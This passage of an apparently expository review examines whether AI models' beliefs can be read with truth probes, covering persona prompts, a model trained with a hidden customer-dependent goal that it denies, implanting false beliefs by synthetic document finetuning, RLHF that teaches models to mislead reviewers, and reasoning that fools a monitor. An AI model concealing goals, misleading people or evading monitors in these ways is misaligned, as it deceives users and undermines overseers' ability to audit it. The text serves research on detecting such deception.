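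Openly fictional stories changed the scores much less than the conversations did. After the model had apparently written a story about a civilisation inside the Sun, its scores for questions about the story hardly moved. A story about a conscious language model that shared Gemma's name moved them somewhat more. The scores therefore change most when the conversation presents the model as holding the view, and having false content in the context isn't enough by itself.

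The change was also partly reversible. Lampinen and colleagues added one more exchange to the chakra conversation, in which the user asks the model to review its answers and the scripted reply criticises them. The margin moved back towards the factual answers but did not become positive. The same exchange lowered the margin for general questions, although the model still answered 94.8% of them correctly.

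A 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma showed similar but somewhat weaker reversals, and a 4-billion-parameter version showed little change, perhaps because it is worse at using a long context. These results give no reason to expect larger models to have more stable truth scores.

Earlier work had already found that context can move a truth direction. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) tested three probing methods on four models and found that a claim's score depended on relevant context, as it should, but also shifted considerably with irrelevant context. Sturgeon and colleagues saw something similar in Llama. Filling the context with biographical facts about the persona raised the raw score of its false beliefs by 0.88 relative to other falsehoods, while unrelated facts from Wikipedia raised it by 0.33.

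### Gemini as Qwen

The Gemini model whose system prompt described it as Qwen may be a better candidate for a real change of belief. Smith and colleagues used ordinary-sounding prompts that gave the assistant a name and a developer. They could sometimes get the model to call itself Gemini again, but only through long questioning with convincing evidence that it should ignore the prompt, or through contrived requests that resembled jailbreaks.

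Less believable roles were easy to undo. After the scenarios from MASK, a collection of prompts that tempt models to lie, the model almost always called itself Gemini again when prompted with "You can stop roleplaying now. Can you tell me about yourself?" The same request worked when the prompt had told the model to "pretend" to be Qwen. Implausible characters, such as political figures, did not produce a lasting change either.

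The plausibility of the prompt seems to matter. Gemini 2.5 Pro often guessed that an AI safety researcher had written the MASK prompts, but most of the models Smith and colleagues tested judged that they might well encounter the Qwen prompt in real use. It is also reasonable for a model to believe what a system prompt says it is called, since little else in the context would tell it.

Smith and colleagues take the contrast with "pretend" as evidence that the model isn't simply obeying the system prompt. However, an instruction to pretend also implies that the role is temporary, so a model that drops the role on request could still be obeying. Smith and colleagues did not use a probe on these conversations or report how often the model kept the identity. The experiment shows that models treat some roles very differently from others, but it can't show what Gemini represented while it called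 itself Qwen.

### A goal that depends on the customer

In the Gemini experiment, nobody can check independently what the model believed. Hollinsworth and colleagues avoided much of this problem by building the difference between two personas into their Bird Labs model, named after the fictional cloud provider it promotes. The personas' system prompts differ only in the last line, which gives the customer's tier. For enterprise customers, the researchers trained the model to imitate a copy of itself whose prompt contained secret instructions about questions on graphics processors (GPUs). For free-tier customers, the training kept the model close to its original behaviour. The model being trained never saw the instructions, so it had to learn the goal in its weights.

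The two personas behaved as intended:

| Test | Enterprise | Free tier |
|---|---|---|
| Recommends Bird Labs when asked about GPUs | 158 of 159 | 0 of 159 |
| Reveals the goal when given a password | 99 of 100 | 1 of 100 |
| Denies the goal when questioned | 92 of 92 | 90 of 90 |

Hollinsworth and colleagues used their contrast score to measure how well the probe distinguished denials of the Bird Labs goal from honest denials of goals that the model did not have. The AUROC was 99.7% for enterprise customers and 75% for free-tier customers. The probe flagged 2% of the free-tier denials, which was no more than its false-alarm rate on honest answers.

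The free-tier persona's denials were honest by design, because that persona has no goal of promoting Bird Labs. If the probe detects the beliefs of the persona that is speaking, it should not flag them. Counting these denials as lies that the probe missed would be a mistake.

The AUROC of 75% is well above guessing, so the activations may still weakly encode the goal. The difference could also come from the questions, since a question about promoting a cloud provider may get a different probe score from one about animal welfare, whichever model answers. Scoring the same answers with the original model, which never learned the goal, would help distinguish these explanations.

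The experiment also shows that "you" can be ambiguous when an auditor asks a model about itself. The denial is true if "you" means the free-tier persona, but badly misleading if it means the network, which will recommend Bird Labs as soon as one line of the system prompt changes. An auditor usually wants to know about the network, and so would need to question more than one persona.

### Why the studies seem to disagree about prompting

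Sturgeon and colleagues found that a prompt changes a model's output far more than it changes what the model represents as true, but Lampinen and colleagues found that a conversation can reverse the truth scores. Both results can be right because the experiments differ in several ways.

| Study | What the researchers read | Claims | Test under challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sturgeon and colleagues | The last token of a claim in the user's message | Science and other beliefs of the persona's era | "Are you sure?" and questions that depend on the claim |
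| Lampinen and colleagues | The assistant's "Yes" or "No" | The topic of the conversation | None, apart from one scripted self-criticism |
| Smith and colleagues | The model's answers, with no probe | The model's own identity | A request to stop role-playing, then longer questioning |
| Hollinsworth and colleagues | The follow-up exchange, with "Yes." and "No." compared | The model's own hidden goal | Questions about the goal, and a password |

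Where the probe reads may contribute to the difference, but it probably doesn't explain most of it. A claim in the user's message is something for the model to assess, whereas a score taken from the character's own words in the assistant's message might depend more on whether they suit the character. But Sturgeon and colleagues report that their results did not change significantly when they put the claims in the assistant's messages instead.

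The choice of claims seems more important. A prompt that describes Darwin does not need to mention the aether, so the model has to infer that he would have believed in it. In the chakra conversation, the assistant spends several turns advocating the ideas that the questions are about. Gemma was also less accurate on those questions to begin with, at 77.8% compared with 99.0% on general questions. A weakly held answer that the context keeps contradicting should be easier to overturn than a well-known fact that the context never mentions.

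The two measures also respond differently to the same change. Sturgeon and colleagues measure how far a false claim has moved towards the level of true statements, so a small movement gives a small result. The margin compares the scores of a true and a false answer to the same question, so a small change can turn it negative if the two started close together. It can also turn negative when the true answer's score falls, even if the false answer's score does not rise.

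To test these explanations against each other, researchers could have a model prompted to play Darwin argue for the aether over ten turns, then score the claim with both methods and challenge the character on it. If the margin reversed but the character gave up the claim when first asked "Are you sure?", the studies' results would differ mainly because they measured different things. If the character instead defended the claim and reasoned from it, the conversation would have had an effect that a short prompt does not.

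### Belief or fit with the role

When a probe's truth score rises for a character's false claim, the model may now represent the claim as true, or the probe may be tracking what fits the role. An ordinary truth probe misses the falsehood in both cases, but in the second case a better probe might still find the true answer along a different direction in the model's activations.

The argument between the two copies of a model favours the view that the model is playing a role, not changing its beliefs. So does the fact that a script by another model works about as well as a conversation that the model wrote itself. Neither is decisive, because belief in the operational sense can be specific to a context and could last for only one message, though that would be strange. Lampinen and colleagues also read the activations after the answer was in place, so they can't show that the model used what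 the probe found when it chose an answer.

However, Sturgeon and colleagues have evidence that their probe did not simply detect what the character would say. They trained another probe to separate the falsehoods that a persona would accept from those it would reject, and it was 95.2% accurate. This persona probe's direction was almost perpendicular to the truth direction (a cosine of −0.003, where 1 would mean the same direction), so the model can apparently represent what Darwin would have believed separately from what is true. After character training, when they removed the persona probe's direction from the activations, 61% of the shift in truth scores remained on Llama and 78% on Qwen. This suggests that character training changed the model's representation of truth to some extent, and not just its representation of the role.

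Nobody has shown the same separation in the chakra conversation. The opposite-day training removed one confusion between truth and expected behaviour, but a probe may need training examples from many kinds of role-play to separate truth from the role, just as the probe in Jayabahu's game needed examples from both allies and rivals. A fair test would be to train a probe on a dozen role-play conversations and apply it to a new one. If the probe still identified the factual answers, the model would have retained the truth throughout.

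The other important evidence is how the model uses a claim. A model that believes a claim should reason from it and defend it, but models playing prompted or lightly finetuned personas mostly do neither. Slocum and colleagues likewise found that when only a prompt supported a claim, a truth probe could classify it as true, yet the model could abandon it when challenged. A model playing a character therefore probably still represents the truth about well-established facts, and a lie detector could use that representation. This is less certain for claims about the model itself, because the context may be the model's best evidence about them.

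Having the model leave the role doesn't settle those claims either. If Marks and colleagues are right, the Assistant is also a character, and a model that stops playing Qwen or Darwin goes back to playing the Assistant. Its answers then show what the Assistant represents as true. That standard is good enough for the boiling point of water, but the Assistant may represent the answer to "Do you have a hidden goal?" no more accurately than the free-tier persona represented the facts about Bird Labs.

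## Can training make a model believe something false?

A model that plays Darwin probably still represents the facts about DNA, but training might remove them. Unlike a prompt, training changes the weights the model uses in every later conversation. Character training and emergent misalignment moved some truth scores only part of the way from false to true. Slocum and colleagues attempted a complete replacement by training models to treat a chosen falsehood as ordinary knowledge, then measured how well this worked. For falsehoods implanted this way, the share with retained truth, k, could be close to 0.

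### From an imagined world to 40,000 documents

Synthetic document finetuning begins with a several-paragraph description of a world in which the false claim is true. The description includes background, supporting evidence and consequences, because the claim alone leaves too much unspecified. For example, the claim that gravity weakens with the cube of distance doesn't include whether the Earth's year would still be the same length.

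Researchers then turn the description into training data:

1. A language model proposes kinds of document that could mention the claim, such as textbooks, news articles and academic papers.
2. It thinks of specific documents of each kind and writes them, at about 500 tokens each.
3. It criticises and revises the drafts. Revisions help most when they make a document more consistent with the imagined world and more direct about the claim. Realism matters much less.
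4. The researchers put the same tag at the start of every document and mix 40,000 documents with 40,000 ordinary web pages.
5. They train a finished chat model to predict the text of this mixture, apart from the tag.

The web pages and the tag are meant to stop the model from bringing up the claim in unrelated conversations, but they don't remove every side effect. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) found that this kind of training also leaves traces in a model's activations. Using fewer documents or more ordinary text weakens those traces but also affects how far the model adopts the claim.

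Using fewer documents or more ordinary text weakens those traces, but it also affects how far the model adopts the claim.

Slocum and colleagues mostly trained Llama 3.3 70B, on one claim at a time. They compared this with two methods that need less compute. For prompting, Claude wrote 20 system prompts intended to be as convincing as possible, and the researchers kept the most effective one. For direct editing, they used AlphaEdit, an algorithm that changes the weights of a chosen layer so that the model retrieves a different answer about a subject, such as 450°F instead of 350°F for the best temperature to bake a cake. AlphaEdit handles single substitutions, so they had to break each description into one-sentence claims.

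Training on paraphrases of the original description was enough to make a model repeat the claim when asked about it directly, but a model trained on many different kinds of document was much better at using the claim in other contexts.

### Four grades of falsehood

The 24 false claims range from the absurd to the unremarkable. The "cutoff" is the date at which the model's original training data ends.

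| Grade | Claims | Example | What it contradicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egregious | 9 | Gravity follows an inverse-cube law | Basic science or history |
| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Technical knowledge |
| Before the cutoff | 5 | Kansas voters removed abortion protections from the state constitution in August 2022 | Reports of a recent event |
| After the cutoff | 5 | The US abandoned its "Liberation Day" tariffs within days of announcing them | Nothing in the original training data |

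Slocum and colleagues class the cake claim as egregious. The label seems fair because the imagined bakers not only use the wrong oven temperature but also add frozen butter and a quarter of a cup of vanilla extract.

The plausibility of a false claim predicted fairly well how successfully training made the model believe it. The probability that the original model gave to the false answers accounted for roughly 60% of the variation between claims on most measures. Less plausible claims also needed more documents. One egregious claim was that programmers widely use an "ignore below" comment to make reviewers skip code. After training on 40,000 different documents, the model agreed with this claim in 80% of its answers to open questions. After the same amount of training on only 2,000 documents, repeated many times, it agreed in 50%.

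### Baking at 450°F

A model that believes the cake claim should use it in tasks that don't mention it. Slocum and colleagues asked for code for a smart oven and a web page with a sample recipe, and they asked about heat safety in commercial bakeries. They also asked for an estimate of what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment, which depends on how long ovens last and therefore on how hot they run. In a sample answer to the maintenance question, the trained model used 450°F in its reasoning.

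The researchers used another model to classify each answer as fitting the false claim or the truth, and discarded ambiguous answers. Across the 24 claims, both prompting and document training usually led models to use the false claim, although less often in practical tasks when the claim was egregious. Direct editing mostly failed. Some effects appeared in tasks only distantly related to the claim. For example, a model that had learned the false claim that traders unconsciously favour prices at Fibonacci ratios was asked to estimate the tuition income of certain finance courses, and it cited the invented research as a reason for the courses' growth.

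When the researchers challenged the models, those trained on a false claim tended to hold to it more firmly than those that had only read it in a prompt. In one test, a system prompt told the model that it had just been finetuned on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. The model trained on the Kansas claim still reported that the amendment had passed by 52% to 48%. The prompted model correctly answered that voters had defeated it, so it could evidently still retrieve the truth. Trained models also tended to keep their position through four turns of debate with a model that argued against them, while prompted models often gave in.

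Longer reasoning made little difference. Slocum and colleagues implanted six claims in Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, and had it think critically for up to about 1,200 tokens. In one transcript, the model wrote that 350°F was common advice for cakes but still chose 450°F. The models switched positions during their reasoning in at most 10% of cases. This could mean that the beliefs are deep, or that nobody had trained the models to question them.

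Evidence in the context was more effective than argument at getting trained models to abandon the false claims. When a simulated web search returned a detailed account of the truth, the models gave up many of them. But a search that returned the false account similarly led the original model, which had none of this training, to accept false claims. The result is therefore better evidence of how readily models defer to search results than of how firmly the trained models held the implanted claims.

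### A law of gravity that fails under criticism

Under Newton's law of gravity, the force between two masses is proportional to 1/r², where r is the distance between them, but the implanted version changes this to 1/r³. Doubling the distance would then reduce the force to an eighth instead of a quarter.

The trained model used the false cube law to solve physics problems, and the law also affected its estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. But the model could identify the error when it was shown a text stating the law and asked what was wrong with it.

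So the model could still produce the correct law, at least in some contexts. What it represented while solving the problems is less clear. It might have represented the cube law as false and used it anyway, in which case a good truth probe could have detected this. Or it might have represented the cube law as true until the request for criticism changed that. We can't tell which from its behaviour alone.

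The false claim about cake may be easier to sustain than the one about gravity because it conflicts with less of what the model already knows. A model can change one temperature and keep most of its knowledge of chemistry and cooking, whereas the inverse-square law is tied to orbits, tides and much of what a physics course teaches. This is only a conjecture, since the reported cake and gravity examples come from different tests.

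### Ordinary truth probes

The most important result for lie detection comes from the model's activations. Slocum and colleagues trained truth probes on 200 statements unrelated to the implanted claims, such as ones about whether a particular airline is a company. They then ran the probes on multiple-choice questions about each claim, once with the false answer filled in and once with the true one.

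A question counted as a success only if the probe misclassified both answers. Suppose the probe scores the false statement "the Kansas amendment passed" at 0.8 and the true statement "the amendment failed" at 0.6. Both scores are above 0.5, so it classifies both statements as true, and the question doesn't count as a success. If the second score were 0.3, the probe would have both wrong and the question would count.

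Even by this strict measure, the probes usually classified the implanted falsehood as true and the truth it replaced as false, except for the most egregious claims. A lie detector built on such a probe would miss the false statement about Kansas and would also flag the correct result as a lie if the model stated it.

But prompting also led the probes to classify false claims as true, so a "true" reading doesn't require a lasting belief. The prompt may have changed what the model represented as true during the conversation. Or the probe may have tracked the answer the model was about to give, as in the opposite-day experiment. When Slocum and colleagues added the warning about false finetuning, the probe's truth scores for the false claims fell more in prompted models than in trained ones, which at least matches how the models behaved.

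The probes also worked less well on ordinary chat answers, where they often favoured the false claims even in the original model. Sturgeon and colleagues warn that truth probes may track how likely or coherent a statement is, and training on 40,000 documents that repeat a claim will certainly raise the probability the model gives it.

### Probes that look for implanted falsehoods

A probe trained on general knowledge may have learned the wrong direction. Slocum and colleagues therefore trained *adversarial probes*, whose training data included implanted claims labelled with their real truth values. They implanted 20 false claims and 20 true ones in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and added 20 topics they had not trained the model on. Each probe learned from 59 of these 60 topics and was tested on the one left out. The implanted true claims served as a control, because without them a probe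 could succeed by recognising anything that came from synthetic documents.

These probes caught most of the implanted falsehoods. They missed all the claims about events after the cutoff and three of the five about events shortly before it.

The probe's misses on events after the cutoff are less surprising. The original model had never learned what happened, so training had no truth to displace, and a model that repeats such a claim is simply misinformed. The misses on the three events before the cutoff matter more, because the original training data contradicted the implanted claims. For these events, the probe found no single direction that separated the implanted falsehood from real knowledge.

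That result is limited, since it comes from one model with 8 billion parameters. A probe trained on more topics or combining several layers might have found a difference. In a variant without the implanted true claims, the probe could also use signs of synthetic origin. It identified more of the earlier events as false there, but still often classified two of them as true.

### Being distinguishable is not being disbelieved

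Even when the adversarial probes detected a falsehood, the model may not have doubted it, because a model can represent two statements differently for many other reasons.

Slocum and colleagues split one probe's direction into features, which are patterns of activation that tend to respond to a recognisable topic or property. Some related to falsity, such as a feature for conspiracy theories. Others responded to hypothetical scenarios, or to whether something was normal or unusual. The features for normality probably reflect the wording of the documents, which used words like "surprising" far more often than ordinary web pages do. If the probe flagged a claim for that reason, it had learned how the documents presented the claim, and the model might still believe it.

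A more direct test, based on Herrmann and Levinstein's requirement of use, is to alter the activations along the probe's direction and see whether the model stops setting the oven to 450°F.

There is better evidence that the trained models weren't just pretending. The researchers trained one model on conversations with a system prompt stating that the claims were false and instructing it to pretend they were true. When they removed the prompt, the model no longer endorsed the claims. By contrast, a notice at the top of each training document stating that it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false had little effect, except on egregious claims. Evidently, a model trained on a falsehood can learn either to act as if it were true or to adopt it, depending on how the training presents it.

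None of this gives researchers an independent way to tell what the model believes. Smith and colleagues point out that researchers have to check an implanted belief with the same methods they use for any other belief, and that role-play and changes of context can distort the results in the same way.

### Is implanting like ordinary training?

Slocum and colleagues trained models that had already learned to act as assistants. A false belief picked up in ordinary training could form much earlier and have different side effects. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, found one such side effect, which they call reality drift, in which the model becomes more willing to treat unrelated invented things as real.

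Researchers studied this partly by training models on documents that describe an AI's unusual behaviour, such as a habit of promoting itself. After this training, Qwen3-14B gave Harry Potter a 55% chance of being real, up from 1%. Its estimate for the Tyrell Corporation, a company in the film *Blade Runner*, rose from 3% to 53%.

Their remedy, grafting, trains on the documents before the model has learned to be an assistant, then adds the resulting change to the finished model:

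grafted weights = θ_post + Δ = θ_base + Δ + (θ_post − θ_base)

Here θ_base is the model before assistant training, θ_post is the finished model, and Δ is what the documents changed in θ_base. The right-hand side shows why this imitates earlier training: it starts from the base model, adds the documents' effect, and then adds the effect of assistant training. On five false claims implanted in Qwen3-14B, the results were:

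| Model | Belief in the false claims | Gap between real and made-up things | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 9.8 | 87.3 | 78.9 |
| Documents after assistant training | 92.8 | 67.4 | 63.6 |
| Grafted | 81.8 | 80.5 | 78.1 |

All scores are out of 100, and the gap is the difference in how strongly the model believes each group exists. Most of the belief remains when the damage is much smaller, so the damage doesn't produce the belief.

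Reality drift can also make a truth probe fail. In the Qwen models trained on unusual behaviours, the probe's gap between real and made-up things shrank from 30.0 points to 9.7, mainly because real things scored lower. Such a probe could miss a lie because its scores have become less distinct in general, even though the model hasn't come to believe that particular falsehood. This is probably a smaller problem for the main results of Slocum and colleagues, because they fitted their ordinary probes to the trained models and used a document tag, which largely removed the drift when Nutter and colleagues tried one. On Llama 3.3 70B, the original model's probe also remained almost as good at separating real from fictional things.

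Nutter and colleagues also ran a test closer to the order used for real models, with training on documents first and assistant training afterwards. The model came to believe in things the documents had invented (about 94%, against 53% for a control), while its belief in other made-up things rose by only 5 points. Implanted beliefs can therefore survive some later training without leaving the model generally confused about what exists. But these were beliefs that invented things exist, so there was no well-known truth to overwrite, and the assistant training was a fraction of what a commercial model receives.

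Implanting beliefs doesn't seem to get harder as models get larger. Slocum and colleagues found that belief stayed level or rose as model size increased from 1 to 72 billion parameters. Nutter and colleagues used documents to instil a concern for animal welfare in the 284-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V4-Flash, although they ran each method only once.

### A belief that did not guide later learning

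Passing the tests of belief depth may still not be enough. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) tested whether an implanted belief affects what a model learns next. The test case was reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by exploiting flaws in the scoring instead of doing the task. Models that learn to reward hack can become misaligned more broadly. A training prompt that calls the hacking acceptable can prevent this broader misalignment, presumably because the model no longer learns that it is a system that misbehaves.

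Jose and Stastny tried to get the same protection by instilling a belief in the model. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour because it helps developers find flaws. The model then expressed this view when asked directly and in related tasks, defended it in debate, and judged its own hacking more favourably.

The researchers then rewarded the model for passing deliberately incorrect coding tests, which taught it to cheat. The belief did not reduce misalignment. Scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across four runs with the documents, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 across five runs without them. Using the prompt on the original model kept misalignment close to that of models that had never learned to cheat.

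Documents could steer later learning when they created a new association, for example between reward hacking and a particular ethical stance. Jose and Stastny think the documents failed here because the model already associated reward hacking with bad behaviour. That fits the results for the 24 claims, where falsehoods were harder to implant when they contradicted more of the model's existing knowledge. However, "reward hacking is acceptable" is a value judgement, so the experiment is weaker evidence about facts like the outcome of a vote. A model might also sincerely believe that reward hacking is acceptable while its training continues to act on older associations.

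### Beliefs about the model itself

An auditor is likely to care more about a model's beliefs about itself than its beliefs about cakes. Several groups have trained models on documents about the models' own behaviour. Hu, Wright and colleagues, in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, found that documents discussing Claude's tendency to reward hack could make a model reward hack more or less often, even though they contained no demonstrations. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, trained models on documents about the specification for how they should behave. Models that then received identical alignment training could end up with different values, depending on which specification they had read about.

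Researchers also use the method to build test models. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) used it to teach Qwen3.5-27B that its own outputs contain a certain marker. The recipe started from 11 key facts, with 75 document types for each fact and 40 ideas for each type, or 33,000 ideas in total. Each idea produced between one and ten documents.

The purpose of those documents was to make the model produce the marker. A model's beliefs about itself are unusual because training it on documents that describe its behaviour can make the description true, whereas training it on documents about the Kansas vote cannot change the result. If the description becomes true, a model that repeats it is neither lying nor mistaken.

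Suppose developers accidentally reward a model for flattering users and also train it on thousands of documents in which it never flatters anyone. When an auditor asks, the model denies flattering people. If training on the documents stopped the flattery, the denial is true. If the flattery continued, the model may believe the documents and be sincerely wrong, or it may represent the denial as false and be lying. Watching the model with users would show whether the denial was true, but distinguishing a sincere error from a lie would require evidence of what the model believed when it answered.

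## Does reward pressure change beliefs or only statements?

Synthetic documents can change a model's beliefs because they repeat a false claim thousands of times. Reinforcement learning supplies no such text. The model writes answers, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and the first model trains to earn high predicted ratings. If people rate convincing falsehoods highly, the model will learn to produce them, but it is less obvious what the model will then represent as true.

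### From a convincing answer to a false belief

In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, each answer changes the model's weights in proportion to

(R − b) · Σₜ ∇ log π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

R is the answer's score, and b is the average score for comparable answers. π is the probability the model gives to token yₜ after the prompt x and the tokens before it, and ∇ is the change in the weights that would raise that probability fastest. The formula has no term for truth or belief. If an answer scores 0.9 and the average is 0.5, training pushes up the probability of every token in it, including the reasoning the model wrote first.

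The reward could still produce a false belief by strengthening motivated reasoning. Suppose graders prefer reports that a project is on schedule, and the model learns to give more weight to good news. If it writes that the remaining work will take a week, that sentence becomes part of the context for the rest of its answer, and the model may come to represent the project as on schedule. This can happen even if no audience punishes lies, as long as the conclusion is rewarded.

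The same reward could also leave the model's beliefs unchanged. The model might learn concealment, representing the project as late but reporting that it is on time. Or it might become indifferent to the truth and write the reassuring report whether or not the project is late.

A truth probe should flag a model that conceals its belief and pass one whose belief has changed. If the model is indifferent to the truth, the result depends on whether its activations still contain the true answer. If they do, a probe could find it even though the model doesn't use it to choose its words. If the model has stopped computing the true answer, its report is close to a reflexive falsehood. Developers can't simply add the probe's output to the reward, because training against a detector can produce a model that passes it without being honest.

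### Wrong programs that looked right

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) was an early study of misleading answers from ordinary RLHF. Wen, Zhong and colleagues trained one small model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. To imitate a hurried reviewer, they rewarded the programming model when its program passed the two simplest tests for the task. People then had three minutes to judge each answer and ten to judge each program.

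Training raised people's approval by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely improved correctness. The share of wrong programs that people accepted rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. For wrong answers about the passages, it rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with one reward model and from 46.7% to 70.2% with another. The trained model's faulty programs could pass all of the three to five tests a reviewer wrote, while the original model's typically failed the first. Models that Wen and colleagues rewarded for actual correctness misled people far less often, so the flaws in the original reward seem to have taught the models to mislead.

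Wen and colleagues then tried a type of deception probe that had reached an AUROC of 99.3% on a "sleeper agent", a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code whenever a trigger appeared in the prompt. That probe was built from the difference between the activations for "yes" and "no" after the question "Are you a helpful AI?" On the model trained with ordinary RLHF, a similar probe did little better than chance, even after they made it more flexible and searched for the best settings.

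The probe may have missed knowing deception, or there may have been none to find. The sleeper agent's context contained the trigger that determined whether it should write bad code, so its activations were likely to differ between good and bad programs. The other model had only learned to write programs that pass simple tests, and with 7 billion parameters, it may often have been unable to tell which of its programs were wrong. Wrong programs that it could not recognize would be errors rather than deception, however convincing they looked. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about what the model believed, though it is good evidence that a probe's success on deliberately trained deception may not carry over to ordinary training.

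### A shopping assistant that stops reporting what it knows

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Machine Bullshit* that RLHF makes models indifferent to truth. "Bullshit" is the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for speech produced without regard to whether it is true.

In their main experiment, a model acts as a shopping assistant. The customer can see only the prices of three products and asks for a particular feature. The model also has a table of the products' features, which the researchers edited so that the cheapest product had the feature, lacked it, or had no entry for it. They then counted how often Llama 3 8B claimed that the product had the feature:

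| Entry in the model's table | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| No entry | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

In one conversation, a customer wanted a television with an OLED screen. Llama 2 7B originally replied that the table gave no panel type for two of the three sets. After RLHF, it said those two "could potentially deliver superior picture quality with deeper blacks".

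To measure indifference, Liang and colleagues compare the model's claims with its beliefs. They estimate a belief p by asking the model a separate multiple-choice question and reading the probability it gives to the answer "true". Their Bullshit Index is

BI = 1 − |r|, where r = ((μ₁ − μ₀) / σ) · √(q(1 − q))

Here μ₁ is the average belief for statements the model claims are true, μ₀ is the average for statements it claims are false, σ is the standard deviation of all beliefs, and q is the share of statements it claims are true. The index is near 0 when claims follow beliefs closely, because r is then near 1, and near 1 when claims are unrelated to beliefs.

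Suppose a model claims that half of a set of statements are true, with μ₁ = 0.8, μ₀ = 0.2 and σ = 0.35. Then r is 0.86 and the index is 0.14. After training, it claims that 90% of them are true, with μ₁ = 0.52 and μ₀ = 0.32. The index rises to 0.83, although the average belief is still 0.5 and σ is still 0.35. A model's claims can therefore become less correlated with its beliefs even if the beliefs don't change.

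In the experiment, RLHF raised the index by 0.285 (95% confidence interval 0.216 to 0.355). Liang and colleagues conclude that the model had mainly become less committed to reporting the truth, rather than confused about it, which counts against the idea that RLHF had changed its beliefs.

The index is much worse at separating indifference from concealment. Liang and colleagues associate lying with r near −1, but that describes a speaker who reverses everything, even denying good news. Suppose a salesman knows which products have a certain feature. Half of them have it, and he always says so. For the other half, he admits that it is missing only once in fifty times. His index is 0.90, although he is lying deliberately.

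When the table had no entry for a feature, the model had no reason to believe that the feature was missing, so its claim was a bluff rather than a lie in the strict sense. Claims rose most steeply in this condition, as we would expect if the model were indifferent to the truth. When the table listed the feature as missing, the truth was in the context, and the model may have represented it while claiming the opposite. The trained model was still more likely to claim a feature that was present than one that was absent, so its claims weren't completely independent of the facts. The study measured the model's beliefs with a separate question, so the answers don't show what the model represented during the sales pitch.

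Liang and colleagues also report high indices for two commercial models on a wider set of scenarios, 0.952 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.987 for GPT-4o. The correlations printed beside them, −0.48 and −0.13, would give only 0.52 and 0.87. Correlations of −0.048 and −0.013 would fit, so someone probably misplaced a decimal point. Asking these models to reason before answering didn't significantly change the index, but it made GPT-4o-mini's answers more misleading in other ways. For example, paltering, the use of true statements to mislead, rose by 11.5 percentage points.

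### Arguing that the principles allow it

If reward can distort a belief through reasoning, the written reasoning should show signs of distortion first. Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, looked for such signs in Llama 3 8B, which they trained in five separate settings. In one, the model earned reward for complying with harmful requests, from a set of 300. In the other four, it advised people facing a choice, and the reward favoured the safe option, the risky option, the immediate payoff and the delayed payoff respectively. Each kind of choice had just under 300 examples. In each of ten rounds, the model wrote 16 responses to every training prompt and then learned from the best and the worst.

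Howe and Carroll then gave the model new prompts together with a "constitution", a list of principles that opposed its training. For example, a model trained to recommend immediate payoffs received principles that favoured long-term benefit. In all five settings, the model followed the principles less as training went on and increasingly argued that they permitted what it had learned to do. In one response, it chose an immediate payoff and played down the long-term alternative by saying "I may not even need it in a year". In another, it argued that a racist essay would be good for society because it would make people angry, raise awareness and so help combat racism.

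A larger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, rated the reasoning from 1 (genuine) to 5 (fully motivated), and the average rating rose steadily with training. One of the researchers independently rated 50 examples, matching the model's rating exactly in 27 and coming within one point of it in 46.

The reasoning could also mislead a monitor. Howe and Carroll had an untrained copy of Llama 3 8B judge whether each response followed the principles. In a growing number of cases as training progressed, this monitor correctly flagged a response when it saw only the final answer but approved it when it also saw the reasoning. With Gemini as the monitor, this happened in at most 2 of 60 cases.

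The experiment doesn't show that the model believed its arguments. Howe and Carroll point out that a model could sincerely believe its own distorted reasoning, but they didn't test for belief. Their main prompt asked the model to state what it thought was the correct response before working through the principles, so it may have written its arguments only to justify a conclusion it had already reached. In a stricter version, the prompt told the model to follow the principles without first giving its own view. The model complied more often, but in most settings its compliance still declined with training.

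The monitor's mistakes are some indirect evidence that the trained model's belief changed. The monitor had the same weights that the trained model started from, and reading the reasoning was enough to reverse the monitor's verdict. The trained model processes the same text as it writes, so the text could affect it in the same way. However, the monitor's verdict is also only a statement, and we don't know what the monitor represented as true either. The principles were at least open enough to interpretation to allow self-persuasion.

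Motivated reasoning of this kind seems to need a motive that training has already instilled. In *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, Pate, He and colleagues (2026) gave ten models the materials from four studies of political opinion. Some of the prompts lead people to side with their party, for instance by warning them that they will have to justify their party affiliation. No model's answers correlated strongly with people's across the experimental conditions, although several models declined to answer too often for a fair comparison. The researchers hadn't assigned the models a party in the main experiments, which may be why prompts about party loyalty had little effect. Howe and Carroll's models, by contrast, had learned a preference through reward before they saw the opposing principles.

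### Does agreeing with a user change the model's answer to itself?

Sycophancy is easier to study than biased reasoning because researchers can choose questions with known answers and first check how the model answers without pressure. Pandey's experiments suggested that models detect a user's error and agree anyway, but research from 2026 makes this less certain.

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) argue in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* that a sycophantic model revises its answer much as it would after reading a textbook. They took exam questions that four models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, had answered correctly, and added a claim that supported a wrong answer. The models sometimes adopted the wrong answer when the claim came from the user, and did so much more often when it came from an apparently credible source, such as an expert or a reference work. The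 effect also grew as the prompt described the source as more accurate.

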